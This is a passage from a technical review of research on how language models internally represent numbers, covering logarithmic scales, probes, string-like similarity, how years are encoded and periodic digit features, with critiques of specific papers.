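| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.19 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
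| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PCA put the numbers in nearly perfect order for five of the six models, with β close to 1 or below it. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction ordered the numbers so poorly that its β means little.

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression and that supervised projections can hide it, but their results support a weaker claim. By their definition, evenly spaced numbers would give β = 10, and with PLS five of the six models are still well below that. Only Mistral-7B is above it, and its value is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28. So much remaining compression is striking because the PLS target was the raw number, which pushes the largest numbers far from the rest.

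The letter strings have a length but no magnitude, yet in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B they were almost as well ordered as the numbers. With PLS, ρ for letters was between 0.81 and 0.93 in all six models. Length could also produce the main result for numbers. The average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from each group to the next, so a model that represented only the number of digits would give β = 1, the same as a perfect logarithmic scale.

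Explained variance is higher for numbers than for letters in every model. Something about numbers gives them a stronger common direction than random letters have, and in Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large the order depends on that same property. For Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the experiment can't separate magnitude from length.

### Twenty-six numbers

Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* uses distances between activations rather than positions along one direction. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers into five short sentences, such as "The number 7 is a quantity", and averaged the number's hidden states over the sentences. The numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. They form 325 pairs.

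Cacioli's main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. In an analysis he had registered before collecting the data, he used rank correlation to compare the distances at each layer with a linear and a logarithmic matrix. The logarithmic matrix fitted better at all 16 layers in the second half of each model, whether he measured distance by angle or in a straight line.

Logarithmic distance matched the distances between activations much better than linear distance did. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic matrix correlated with the activation distances at 0.93 to 0.96, and the linear matrix at 0.51 to 0.69. In a regression on the distances themselves, logarithmic distance explained 83% to 88% of the variance, compared with 14% to 32% for linear distance. In a later check on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, logarithmic distance again fit better, though less closely than in Llama.

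Tokenisation can't easily explain this result, because both models show the pattern even though Llama has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers and Mistral splits them into digits. Logarithmic magnitude also accounts for far more of the variance (55% to 63%) than digit count does (8% to 15%). The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of the total variance and sometimes as partial R², which would make each one a share of the variance that the other measure leaves unexplained. On either reading, the result is stronger evidence against tokenisation and digit count as explanations than AlQuabeh and colleagues' result, which is weak on this point.

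Cacioli suggests that training on text produces such a scale because of efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience that a system with limited capacity should separate common values more finely than rare ones. In 500,000 web documents, he found that the frequency of whole numbers fell roughly as *n* to the power −0.77, so small numbers were much more common than large ones. Frequency alone doesn't seem to create the geometry, because 26 nouns with matching frequencies showed no such scale, and the distances between them depended on meaning instead. But the match between the text and the geometry is only a correlation, and testing the explanation properly would require training models on text with altered number frequencies.

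### What those numbers can't reveal

The 26 numbers span a thousandfold range, which makes them good for telling logarithmic from linear spacing. They are poor for detecting anything that depends on the last digit, because all of the 16 numbers above 10 except 15 end in 0, and only 5 and 15 share any other last digit. A feature that repeated every 10 would have the same value for all the round numbers. It would mostly separate them from the single digits, which are usually far from them on a logarithmic scale anyway.

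Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* that different families of models develop nearly equivalent wave-like patterns in their number embeddings. This is a good reason to look for periodic structure, but Cacioli did not test for it. He had planned to do so only if the three curves he fitted (linear, logarithmic and power-law) explained less than 20% of the variance in most layers of some condition, which never happened.

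The paper gives the lowest fit as 0.68, calling it a correlation in the abstract and an R² in the results. It passes the threshold either way, but that threshold can't rule out periodic encoding, because a logarithmic scale can explain most of the variance while a smaller periodic part explains much of the rest. The paper found "no evidence of residual periodic encoding" only because it didn't test for it.

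The control for digits is also narrow, since it covers only how many digits a number has and not which digits they are. Cacioli argues that his controls address the finding by Marjieh and colleagues that models mix numerical with string similarity, but he didn't include a matrix of edit distances.

In his follow-up, Cacioli measured distances among more closely spaced numbers: the integers from 4 to 20, and 13 numbers from 70 to 130. The results show how much a wide range can hide. The table gives the highest correlation at any of the main layers for logarithmic distance alone, and for logarithmic distance with an added jump where the number of digits changes.

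| Model | 4–20, logarithmic | 70–130, logarithmic | 70–130, with a jump at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Around 100, logarithmic distance only weakly predicts which numbers' activations are close together. This is partly because the range is narrow. The natural logarithms of 70 and 130 differ by 0.62, compared with 6.9 for 1 and 1,000, so other influences are easier to see. A logarithmic scale describes the relative positions of 5, 50 and 500 well, but not those of 85, 95 and 105. Even after accounting for the jump, most models' distances in this range remain largely unexplained.

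### Numbers in ordinary text

Short, repeated sentences also help produce tidy results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) took numbers from ordinary web text and sorted them by order of magnitude, from single digits to hundreds of millions. In two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, linear probes could still estimate the order of magnitude, with a best R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples. But when they averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude and applied PCA, the averages showed no clear progression. It took four or five directions to describe 90% of the variation among them.

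The lack of order is stronger evidence against a number line than the number of directions, because a logarithmic line can bend through several dimensions, as it did in the scaling maps. The order may be missing because numbers in ordinary text serve as prices, dates, page numbers and many other things, so each average mixes contexts in which the geometry may differ.

Yuchi and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when they moved from artificial prompts to scientific papers. Their probes on Mistral-7B recovered numbers with a median error of 2.3% in the prompts and 19.06% in the papers. They attribute the lower error to overfitting to a very specific format, and suggest that numbers with different roles in papers may occupy different parts of the hidden state.

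### How logarithmic spacing and linear probes can both be right

Cacioli reconciles his findings with Zhu and colleagues' by arguing that linear probes still work because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. This argument is unnecessary for probes that predict the logarithm, and even a probe that recovered the raw value would be compatible with logarithmic distances.

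If a hidden state had just two entries, log₂ *x* and *x*/1,000, the numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 would lie at about (3.32, 0.01), (6.64, 0.1) and (9.97, 1). The distance from 10 to 100 would be about 3.3 and the distance from 100 to 1,000 about 3.4, which would suggest a logarithmic scale. But a probe that ignored the first entry and multiplied the second by 1,000 would recover every number exactly, which would suggest an evenly spaced scale.

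More dimensions give a linear probe much more freedom. If *n* points need *n* − 1 dimensions, as they do under the log-linear distance, some weighted sum plus a constant can give them any *n* values, including the numbers, their logarithms or a random shuffle. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so its R² was 1.0 at every layer and could not help him choose between layers. Even a probe that succeeds on new numbers may rely on a small part of what the vectors contain. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, although principal components explained less than 40% of the embeddings' variance.

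Current evidence suggests that the distances between numbers' activations depend mostly on differences in logarithmic magnitude when the numbers span a wide range and appear in simple sentences. It also suggests that a linear probe can recover a number's approximate value in many more settings.

### Do the models compare numbers as people do?

The usual explanation for Weber's law in people combines logarithmic spacing with noise, which makes nearby points on the scale hard to tell apart. Cacioli tested whether the models' choices also depend on the ratio between quantities by asking them which of two expressions was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". He summarised the answers as a Weber fraction, the relative difference a respondent needs to tell two quantities apart. In people it is usually between 0.10 and 0.25.

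| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.201 | 0.039 to 0.360 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.179 | 0.037 to 1.533 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 74.8% | 0.529 | not given |

Two of the three estimates fall in the human range, but the intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence of a match. Llama's accuracy also rises more slowly than a human observer's as the ratio between the quantities grows. In the standard model of noisy comparison, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would be right about 57% of the time when one quantity is 5% larger than the other, and almost always when it is three times as large. Llama was right 75.2% of the time at the smaller ratio and 89.2% at the larger. Its misses at the larger ratio probably reflect some other kind of error, such as misreading an expression, which a single Weber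 fraction can't distinguish from noise in the comparison.

Mistral scored exactly 50% when choosing the larger of two ordinary numerals, which looks more like a problem with one prompt than the faulty link between representation and answers that Cacioli infers. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama and Mistral both scored above 97% on numeral comparisons, and the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9% in the follow-up. These scores make it doubtful that a faulty link explains Mistral's different behaviour, as Cacioli proposes.

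The hidden states for durations and distances also followed a logarithmic scale, but Llama and Mistral compared these quantities no better than chance. The items came in mixed units, such as minutes and hours, and the hidden states for equal amounts in different units were less similar than those for different amounts in the same unit. The geometry seems to be tied to the wording, so it may not be a scale of duration or length that a model could use for comparison.

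In a third paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much each number's hidden states varied across the five sentences, and tested whether this variation grew in proportion to the number, as it does in animals' estimates of quantity. Instead, it shrank slightly as the numbers grew. It closely followed how common each number is in text (a correlation of about 0.84), perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts.

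Cacioli concludes that the models have the geometry of a biological number sense without its noise. But a logarithmic number line accounts for Weber's law with noise of constant size. Noise that grows with the number belongs to the rival account, in which the line is evenly spaced. Between 1 and 1,000, the spread over the whole hidden state fell by about a fifth to a quarter, which is much closer to constant than to a thousandfold increase. Along the main magnitude direction it fell more steeply, by nearly three-quarters in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The spread is also only a rough substitute for noise, because it measures differences between five fixed sentences.

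### Changing the hidden states

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B uses the values their probes could read. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the digit 7 with one from a problem that began with 9999. The model answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so the change affected only that digit. They could also read a number's value at later positions in the prompt, but replacing the hidden states there had almost no effect, except at the last token.

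In another test, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction for the answer at layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger in up to 73% of cases. This is evidence that the model uses something close to that direction, though pushing along it gives only crude control. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515.

Cacioli made a similar change for comparisons, moving hidden states along the direction that predicts a number's logarithm. At layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as moving them in random directions did. At layer 23, where the distances fitted the logarithmic matrix best, moving them along the logarithm direction had only 1.22 times the effect of a random direction.

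The size of that later effect is uncertain because the paper's table lists it as 0.1 percentage points and the discussion as 1.1. The figure of 1.1 is probably correct, since the discussion gives the random effect as 0.9 points, and 1.1 divided by 0.9 is the reported ratio of 1.22. The early layer's effect is 2.5 times the late layer's if the figure is 1.1, but 28 times if it is 0.1. In Mistral, specificity differs less between layers, with an effect 2.85 times that of random directions at layer 13 and 2.29 times at layer 22.

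The follow-up used the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest, and found a steeper decline in Llama. The change in the model's confidence, measured in logits, fell from 0.621 at layer 5 to 0.018 at layer 16. The change at layer 16 was still about eleven times the effect of a random direction.

Cacioli infers that the layers with the clearest geometry do not carry out the comparison. He cites Zhu and colleagues as having found that late layers only store numbers, but their remark was about positions in the prompt, not layers. Their results do suggest a simpler explanation for his. In Mistral-7B, replacing the hidden states at the digits changed the sum mainly before layer 14, and after layer 20 the last token mattered instead. If comparisons work the same way, the relevant information about a number has already moved to later positions by layer 23, and changing the number's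 own hidden state is too late to affect the answer. The clear geometry there could be left over from a representation that the model used earlier.

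## How does the geometry change with context?

Most of the experiments described so far used a single wording of the question. If a new wording produces a different matrix from the same numerals, the geometry depends on the question as well as the numbers.

### Telling the model how to read the digits

Marjieh and colleagues repeated their rating experiment with each numeral written in Python notation, either as int(785), which marks it as an integer, or as str(785), which marks it as a string. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. With int(), GPT-4o's matrix no longer had blocks along its diagonal.

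The table gives the average R² over the six models. The last three columns split the combined R² into the part only the ratio explains, the part only edit distance explains, and the part either could explain.

| Prompt | Log-linear alone | Edit alone | Both | Only log-linear | Only edit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No hint | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
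| str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Marjieh and colleagues conclude that context can reduce the string-like part but not eliminate it. With int(), the share that only edit distance explains falls by about a third, from 0.12 to 0.08. But in a hypothetical model with exactly these average shares, string similarity would still get about 0.37 of the total weight with int(), compared with 0.44 with no hint and 0.57 with str(). Above a weight of 0.26, 785 is more similar to 685 than to 791, so this model would still wrongly treat 685 as the closer number when the prompt marks all three as integers.

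Even with the str() prompt, the ratings still depend on quantity to a surprising degree. The ratio explains a share of 0.31 that edit distance can't, more than edit distance explains by itself. The prompt may be partly responsible, because each line still began with the label "Number:". In Python, str(785) also converts the integer 785 to text, so the hint itself involves a number. The unexplained share rises from 0.27 to 0.38, perhaps because edit distance is too coarse to describe how models compare strings.

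Each hint had only one wording. Putting the numerals in quotation marks, or calling them product codes, would show whether the effect comes from the numeral's type or from these particular Python snippets.

For GPT-4o and the numbers up to 1,999, Marjieh and colleagues also replaced "similar" with "closer", which suggests quantity more strongly. The similarity matrix changed in the same direction as with int(), but it kept pronounced stripes, especially among the larger numbers. They show this result only in a figure. GPT-4o probably receives each numeral above 999 as two tokens, which could make shared digits easier to detect.

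### Writing the numbers in another base

For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Marjieh and colleagues also wrote the numbers 0 to 999 in base 4 and base 8, with labels such as "Base 4 number:". They reasoned that a model that relies on edit distance should do so however uncommon the base. Edit distance did contribute in every base, and in base 4 it overtook the ratio for two of the models. These are the R² values for each measure alone:

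| Model | Base 10, log-linear | Base 10, edit | Base 4, log-linear | Base 4, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The overlap between the measures can't fully account for the base-4 figures. If the ratings followed the ratio plus random error, edit distance could explain some of their variance, but no more than the ratio does.

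The models may rely on strings in general, including in base 10, or they may fall back on spelling only when they can't work out the quantity. To find that 30101 in base 4 is 785, a model has to add 3 × 256, 16 and 1, and the prompt told it to reply with only a rating. Both explanations predict that edit distance will keep its influence, but only the second predicts that the fit to the ratio will drop by more than half, as it did for Llama-3.1-70b.

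Other research makes a fallback plausible. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues found in *1,729 vs. 1729* that models are substantially less accurate when numerals appear in scripts or formats rare in training text, even though the arithmetic is identical. The hidden states also seem to encode numbers mainly in base 10. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), probes on Llama 3 8B recovered all of a number's decimal digits 91% of the time, but its digits in other bases typically at most 20% of the time.

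The fallback interpretation is less convincing for GPT-4o, which solved every problem in an experiment on non-decimal bases in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025). That doesn't mean it converts numerals before giving a quick rating. But edit distance already explained 36% of the variance in its base-10 ratings, so the evidence that it generally relies on spelling doesn't depend on the base test.

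A model could also ignore the base-4 label and read 30101 as thirty thousand one hundred and one. For example, 255 and 256 are written 3333 and 10000 in base 4. Their true ratio is 0.996, but it becomes 0.33 if they are read as decimals, and the two strings share no digits. A model that compared the decimal readings would therefore seem to be comparing strings for this pair. Adding the decimal reading as a third measure in the regression would test for this.

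Changing the base also makes many numerals longer. In base 10 they have at most three digits, but 999 becomes 1747 in base 8 and 33213 in base 4. About 49% of the numerals in base 8 and 94% in base 4 have four or more digits, so even a tokenizer with a token for every three-digit number has to split them. Some of the digits that two numerals share then reach the model as shared tokens. A fair comparison would use ordinary base-10 numerals of the same length.

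### The same digits as numbers and as years

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of numerals from 1525 to 2524, once calling them numbers and once calling them years. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, four Llama 3 models and six Qwen2.5 models. Since the digits were identical, any difference between the two sets of ratings had to come from the wording.

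Li and colleagues expected the models to judge years from the standpoint of the present, with years blurring together as they recede from it in either direction. They expressed this as a reference-log-linear distance centred on 2025:

$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \begin{cases} \big|\log|2025-i| - \log|2025-j|\big| & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are on the same side of 2025} \\ \big|\log|2025-i| + \log|2025-j|\big| & \text{if they are on opposite sides} \end{cases}$$

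By this formula, 1525 and 1625 are only 0.22 apart, because they are 500 and 400 years from 2025, while 1925 and 2015 are 2.30 apart. The table gives the R² of each measure alone for the two wordings.

| Model | Numbers: log-linear | Numbers: edit | Numbers: reference | Years: log-linear | Years: edit | Years: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
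| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
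| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Log-linear distance was the best predictor for nine of the 12 models when the prompt used the word "number". With "year", it was the best for only two, and the reference distance was the best for six. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference point in time and compress time logarithmically around it.

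The table clearly shows that the wording changes the matrix, but it supports this account of how it does so less strongly. The reference distance becomes a better predictor than log-linear distance mainly because the fit to log-linear distance drops sharply. The R² for the reference distance rises in only three models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and for GPT-4o the reference distance was already the best predictor when the prompt used the word "number".

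A good fit to the formula is also weak evidence of compression. Two years on the same side of 2025 are usually about 1 apart, while two years on opposite sides are usually about 10 apart, because the formula adds their logarithms instead of subtracting them. Whether a pair straddles 2025 therefore accounts for about 94% of the variation in distance. A model that only sorted years into past and future, with no logarithmic scale, would fit the formula very well. A model that sorted them by first digit, which changes from 1 to 2 at the year 2000, would fit it less well but still to some degree. The formula behaves oddly near the present, where 2024 and 2026 are 0 apart but 2023 and 2024 are 0.69 apart.

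A check that doesn't use the formula gives better evidence for a reference point. Li and colleagues moved a five-year window along the diagonal and looked for the place where neighbouring years were least similar. They found a fairly clear minimum in five models, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. If the change of first digit had caused these minima, they would have been at 2000.

The year a model treats as the present can depend on how it is tested. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and recorded the year at which the most likely verb changed from the past tense to the present or future. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this was 2022. In instruction-tuned models, naming a different current year in the prompt changed the answer to a direct question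 94.6% of the time, but shifted the year at which the tense changed only 1.7% of the time. This makes 2025 a somewhat arbitrary reference point, but using 2022 instead would put only about 0.6% of pairs on different sides.

The edit-distance columns also call for caution, because spelling and quantity overlap much more from 1525 to 2524 than from 0 to 999. In the higher range, the first digit separates the lower half from the upper half. By a rough calculation, edit distance and log-linear distance have a correlation of about 0.6 there, so ratings that followed quantity perfectly would still give edit distance an R² of about 0.36. Li and colleagues didn't fit the measures together, so their figures don't isolate how much of the variation spelling alone explains.

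The ratings of four-digit decimals help interpret the test in other bases. For Llama-3.1-70b, edit distance has an R² of 0.36 on these decimals and 0.37 in base 4, so a high R² for edit distance doesn't require an unfamiliar base. But log-linear distance has an R² of 0.71 on the decimals and only 0.34 in base 4, so the length of the numbers alone doesn't explain why the fit to quantity fell there.

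### How one word changes the matrix

Because embeddings don't depend on context, the difference between the two matrices has to arise in later layers, which can combine the tokens of 1874 with the word "year". Li and colleagues found that about 0.7% to 1.7% of the neurons they examined in the ten open models responded much more strongly to numerals when they were presented as years. These neurons were mostly in the middle and late layers. In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose in both directions from it. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance for past years.

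Li and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer, on about 500,000 pairs of years, to predict the three distances from the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt. In the Qwen models, log-linear distance became readable first. The reference distance became readable in the middle layers and peaked late, as the score for log-linear distance fell sharply. In the two larger Llama models, the reference distance caught up with log-linear distance by the final layers but did not replace it. Edit distance became more readable in the late layers of several larger models. Li and colleagues describe this as a progression from numerical value to a sense of time. Because the reference distance is mostly a division between past and future, the probes may have detected only that division. Probes on the number prompt would show whether the late changes depend on the word "year".

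Intervening on the hidden states gives firmer evidence that a model starts from a common representation of the digits. In the open model OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction at the last token of a year that controls the tense of the next verb. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from another year changed the predicted tense to match that year. In early layers, the replacement worked more than 90% of the time even when the value came from a four-digit number unrelated to time.

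The division between past and future probably comes from the training text. Li and colleagues argue this from three embedding models, in which the reference distance explained 0.64, 0.57 and 0.52 of the variance in the similarities between years. For the third model, from Google, edit distance did slightly better, at 0.54. In multidimensional scaling maps of the three models, the distant past and the future formed dense clusters. Future years were especially similar to one another, which Li and colleagues suggest is because few documents describe distinct events in them. But embedding models are trained networks too, so their geometry isn't a direct measurement of the text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of OLMo2's training data. The tense changed at 2017 or 2020 in the first-stage data, depending on the method, and at 2023 or 2024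 in the second-stage data. The years at which the models themselves changed tense also moved later between the stages.

### The same numbers in different tasks

Hu and colleagues tested their claim that the relations among numbers stay constant across tasks by putting the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity and primality, five per task. They took hidden states from BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant Qwen2.5-Math, mainly from three-quarters of the way through each model.

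To compare two tasks, they used Procrustes analysis. It shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales one set of points, *X*, to match another, *Y*, as closely as possible:

$$M^2 = \min_{s,R,t} \left\lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y \right\rVert^2$$

Here *s* is the scale, *R* the rotation and *t* the shift. Scaling, rotating and shifting *X* do not change the relative distances within it, so a small remainder *M*² means that the two tasks arrange the numbers in nearly the same shape. The average *M*² was about 0.010. It rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when Hu and colleagues shuffled the numbers, so that 3 in one task might be paired with 8 in the other.

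The gap from the shuffled values shows that the match depends on which number is which. But if the measure is scaled in the usual way, with 1 meaning no match at all, even the shuffled values are fairly low. Part of the agreement may then come from the general shape of the points, since nine equidistant points, for example, would match in any order.

The arrangements of numbers have similar shapes across tasks but lie along different directions. Hu and colleagues took the main directions of variation in one task and measured how much of another task's variance lay along them. In Qwen2.5-Math this was usually less than 20%, although it reached 36% to 42% between sentences about the next number and sentences about the previous one. They then searched for weighted sums of the hidden states that correlate between tasks, and the average correlations were mostly 0.80 to 0.90. These correlations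 are harder to interpret because such a search can find high values by chance when it has many directions to combine and few examples. Hu and colleagues give a shuffled baseline for the Procrustes analysis but not for these correlations.

Qwen2.5-Math also represented parity and magnitude along nearly perpendicular directions, at an angle of 88.8 degrees. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps the two properties separate, so that a task can use one without disturbing the other. But the angle is unremarkable, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are within a few degrees of perpendicular. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 also have the same average, 5, so magnitude doesn't help predict parity. Primality and magnitude were 68.8 degrees apart, and the primes and composites in this range have different averages, 4.25 and 6.75.

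The evidence for stability comes mainly from tasks in which magnitude matters. Hu and colleagues left the parity and primality sentences out of their tests for human-like distance, size and ratio effects because these sentences had a distinct structure, and their correlations with other tasks were also lower. Even among the remaining tasks, Qwen2.5-Math showed the size effect in sentences about larger numbers but not in those about smaller ones. The study also can't be used to test whether string similarity is stable, because all the numerals from 1 to 9 are one edit apart.

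### What is stable and what is not

A change of context preserves the straight-line distances between numbers' hidden states if it shifts them all by the same vector, but not if it stretches some directions more than others. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, separated these kinds of change in three language models and three models that also process images. They gave each model the same texts or images with two different questions, then looked for the simplest transformation that would turn the hidden states from the first question into those from the second.

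When the question changed, a shift common to all the hidden states accounted for the largest share of their movement. But the new question also changed the order of the distances between them, towards the pattern that the new task required. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling can't change that order, so to reproduce most of the change, Cheng and Kriegeskorte needed a transformation that could also mix directions and stretch some more than others. Their result pools six datasets, including texts about emotions and photographs, and only one extends the number sentences of Hu and colleagues. It also concerns the hidden state at the end of the prompt, not at the number. Still, it suggests how Hu and colleagues could find similar shapes in different places while Marjieh and colleagues found that a hint changes the similarity matrix. A prompt that makes spelling count for more would stretch the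 directions that encode spelling.

The most stable feature is a rough ordering by magnitude. It appears in every sentence type about size, arithmetic or order that Hu and colleagues tested, and much of it remains in ratings of numerals marked as strings. Marjieh and colleagues also found some string-like structure under every wording they tried. The balance between magnitude and string structure is not stable, since a few characters of Python raised the string-only share of the variance from 0.08 to 0.21. The ratio between two numbers is also not the right measure of closeness in every context. When a prompt calls the numerals years, whether they fall before or after the present can matter more than how large they are.

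## Do stripes show that the model treats numbers as strings?

Part of the evidence for string-like structure is a set of stripes beside the diagonal in the models' ratings and the integer probe's predictions. Marjieh and colleagues attribute these stripes to string similarity. But two numbers that share a last digit, such as 645 and 785, also leave the same remainder after division by 10. A model that stored only this remainder would produce the same stripes as a model that compared characters.

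### What periodic features predict

A periodic feature repeats as numbers increase. The simplest kind places each number *n* on a circle, at the angle 2π*n*/*T*, so that the position repeats every *T* numbers. The similarity of two numbers on this circle is the dot product of their positions:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} + \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi(a-b)}{T}$$

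All pairs of numbers with the same difference are equally similar, so high similarity at one difference forms a stripe. Researchers most often report periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models. The table shows the sum of the similarities from one circle of each period. Differences of 6 to 9 have the same values as differences of 4 to 1, respectively.

| Difference | 0 or 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
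| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1 |

At every multiple of 10 the sum returns to 3, which gives the same stripes as a shared last digit. The two predictions differ for numbers that fall between the stripes. Edit distance treats all changes of the last digit alike, so 785 is as similar to 782 as it is to 784. With the three circles, 785 is much less similar to 782 than to 784, and it is more similar to 783 and 781, which are also odd, than to either of them.

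A pure digit-identity code would have ten entries, one for each possible last digit, with a 1 for the digit that is present and 0 everywhere else. The similarity of two numbers is then 1 if they share a last digit and 0 if they don't. This code is also a sum of waves:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{10} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ share a last digit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

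The terms are the harmonics of 10, the waves that fit a whole number of times into ten steps. Terms 1, 2 and 5 have periods of 10, 5 and 2. Terms 3 and 4 have periods of 3⅓ and 2½, terms 6 to 9 repeat terms 4 to 1, and term 0 is a constant. A digit-identity code is therefore a periodic code in which every harmonic has the same weight. This means that "string" and "periodic" representations differ partly in how much weight they give each harmonic, rather than being two separate kinds.

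A regression on edit distance can't easily distinguish string comparison from the three-circle sum. Across all differences in the last digit, that sum has a correlation of 0.71 with whether the two digits match. If a model's ratings depended on the sum for each of the three digits, edit distance would still explain roughly half of the variance in the ratings, even though the model never checked whether two characters match.

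### Tens and hundreds

The stripes at differences of 100 also involve the tens digit, which a periodic code can represent in two ways. A smooth code adds circles with periods such as 20, 50 and 100, and the position on each circle shifts slightly whenever the number increases by 1. A digit-wise code has one circle per digit, and the position on the tens circle changes only when the tens digit does. The table compares both codes with edit distance, with each measure scaled so that identical numbers score 1. The smooth code in the table has six equally weighted circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

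| Pair | Edit distance | One circle per digit | Smooth circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 and 299 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 299 and 300 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 780 and 785 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 785 and 791 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 685 and 785 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 285 and 785 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Under all three measures, 685 is closer to 785 than 791 is. A model could therefore judge 685 to be more similar to 785 without comparing characters, even though this is the judgment that looks most like confusing quantity with spelling.

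The step from 299 to 300 is more informative. Edit distance predicts a sharp drop in similarity, and one circle per digit predicts a small drop. Smooth circles predict no change and can't produce blocks, because their similarities depend only on the difference between the two numbers. The blocks in the ratings of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are therefore better evidence that digits matter than the stripes are.

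### Evidence for a circle per digit

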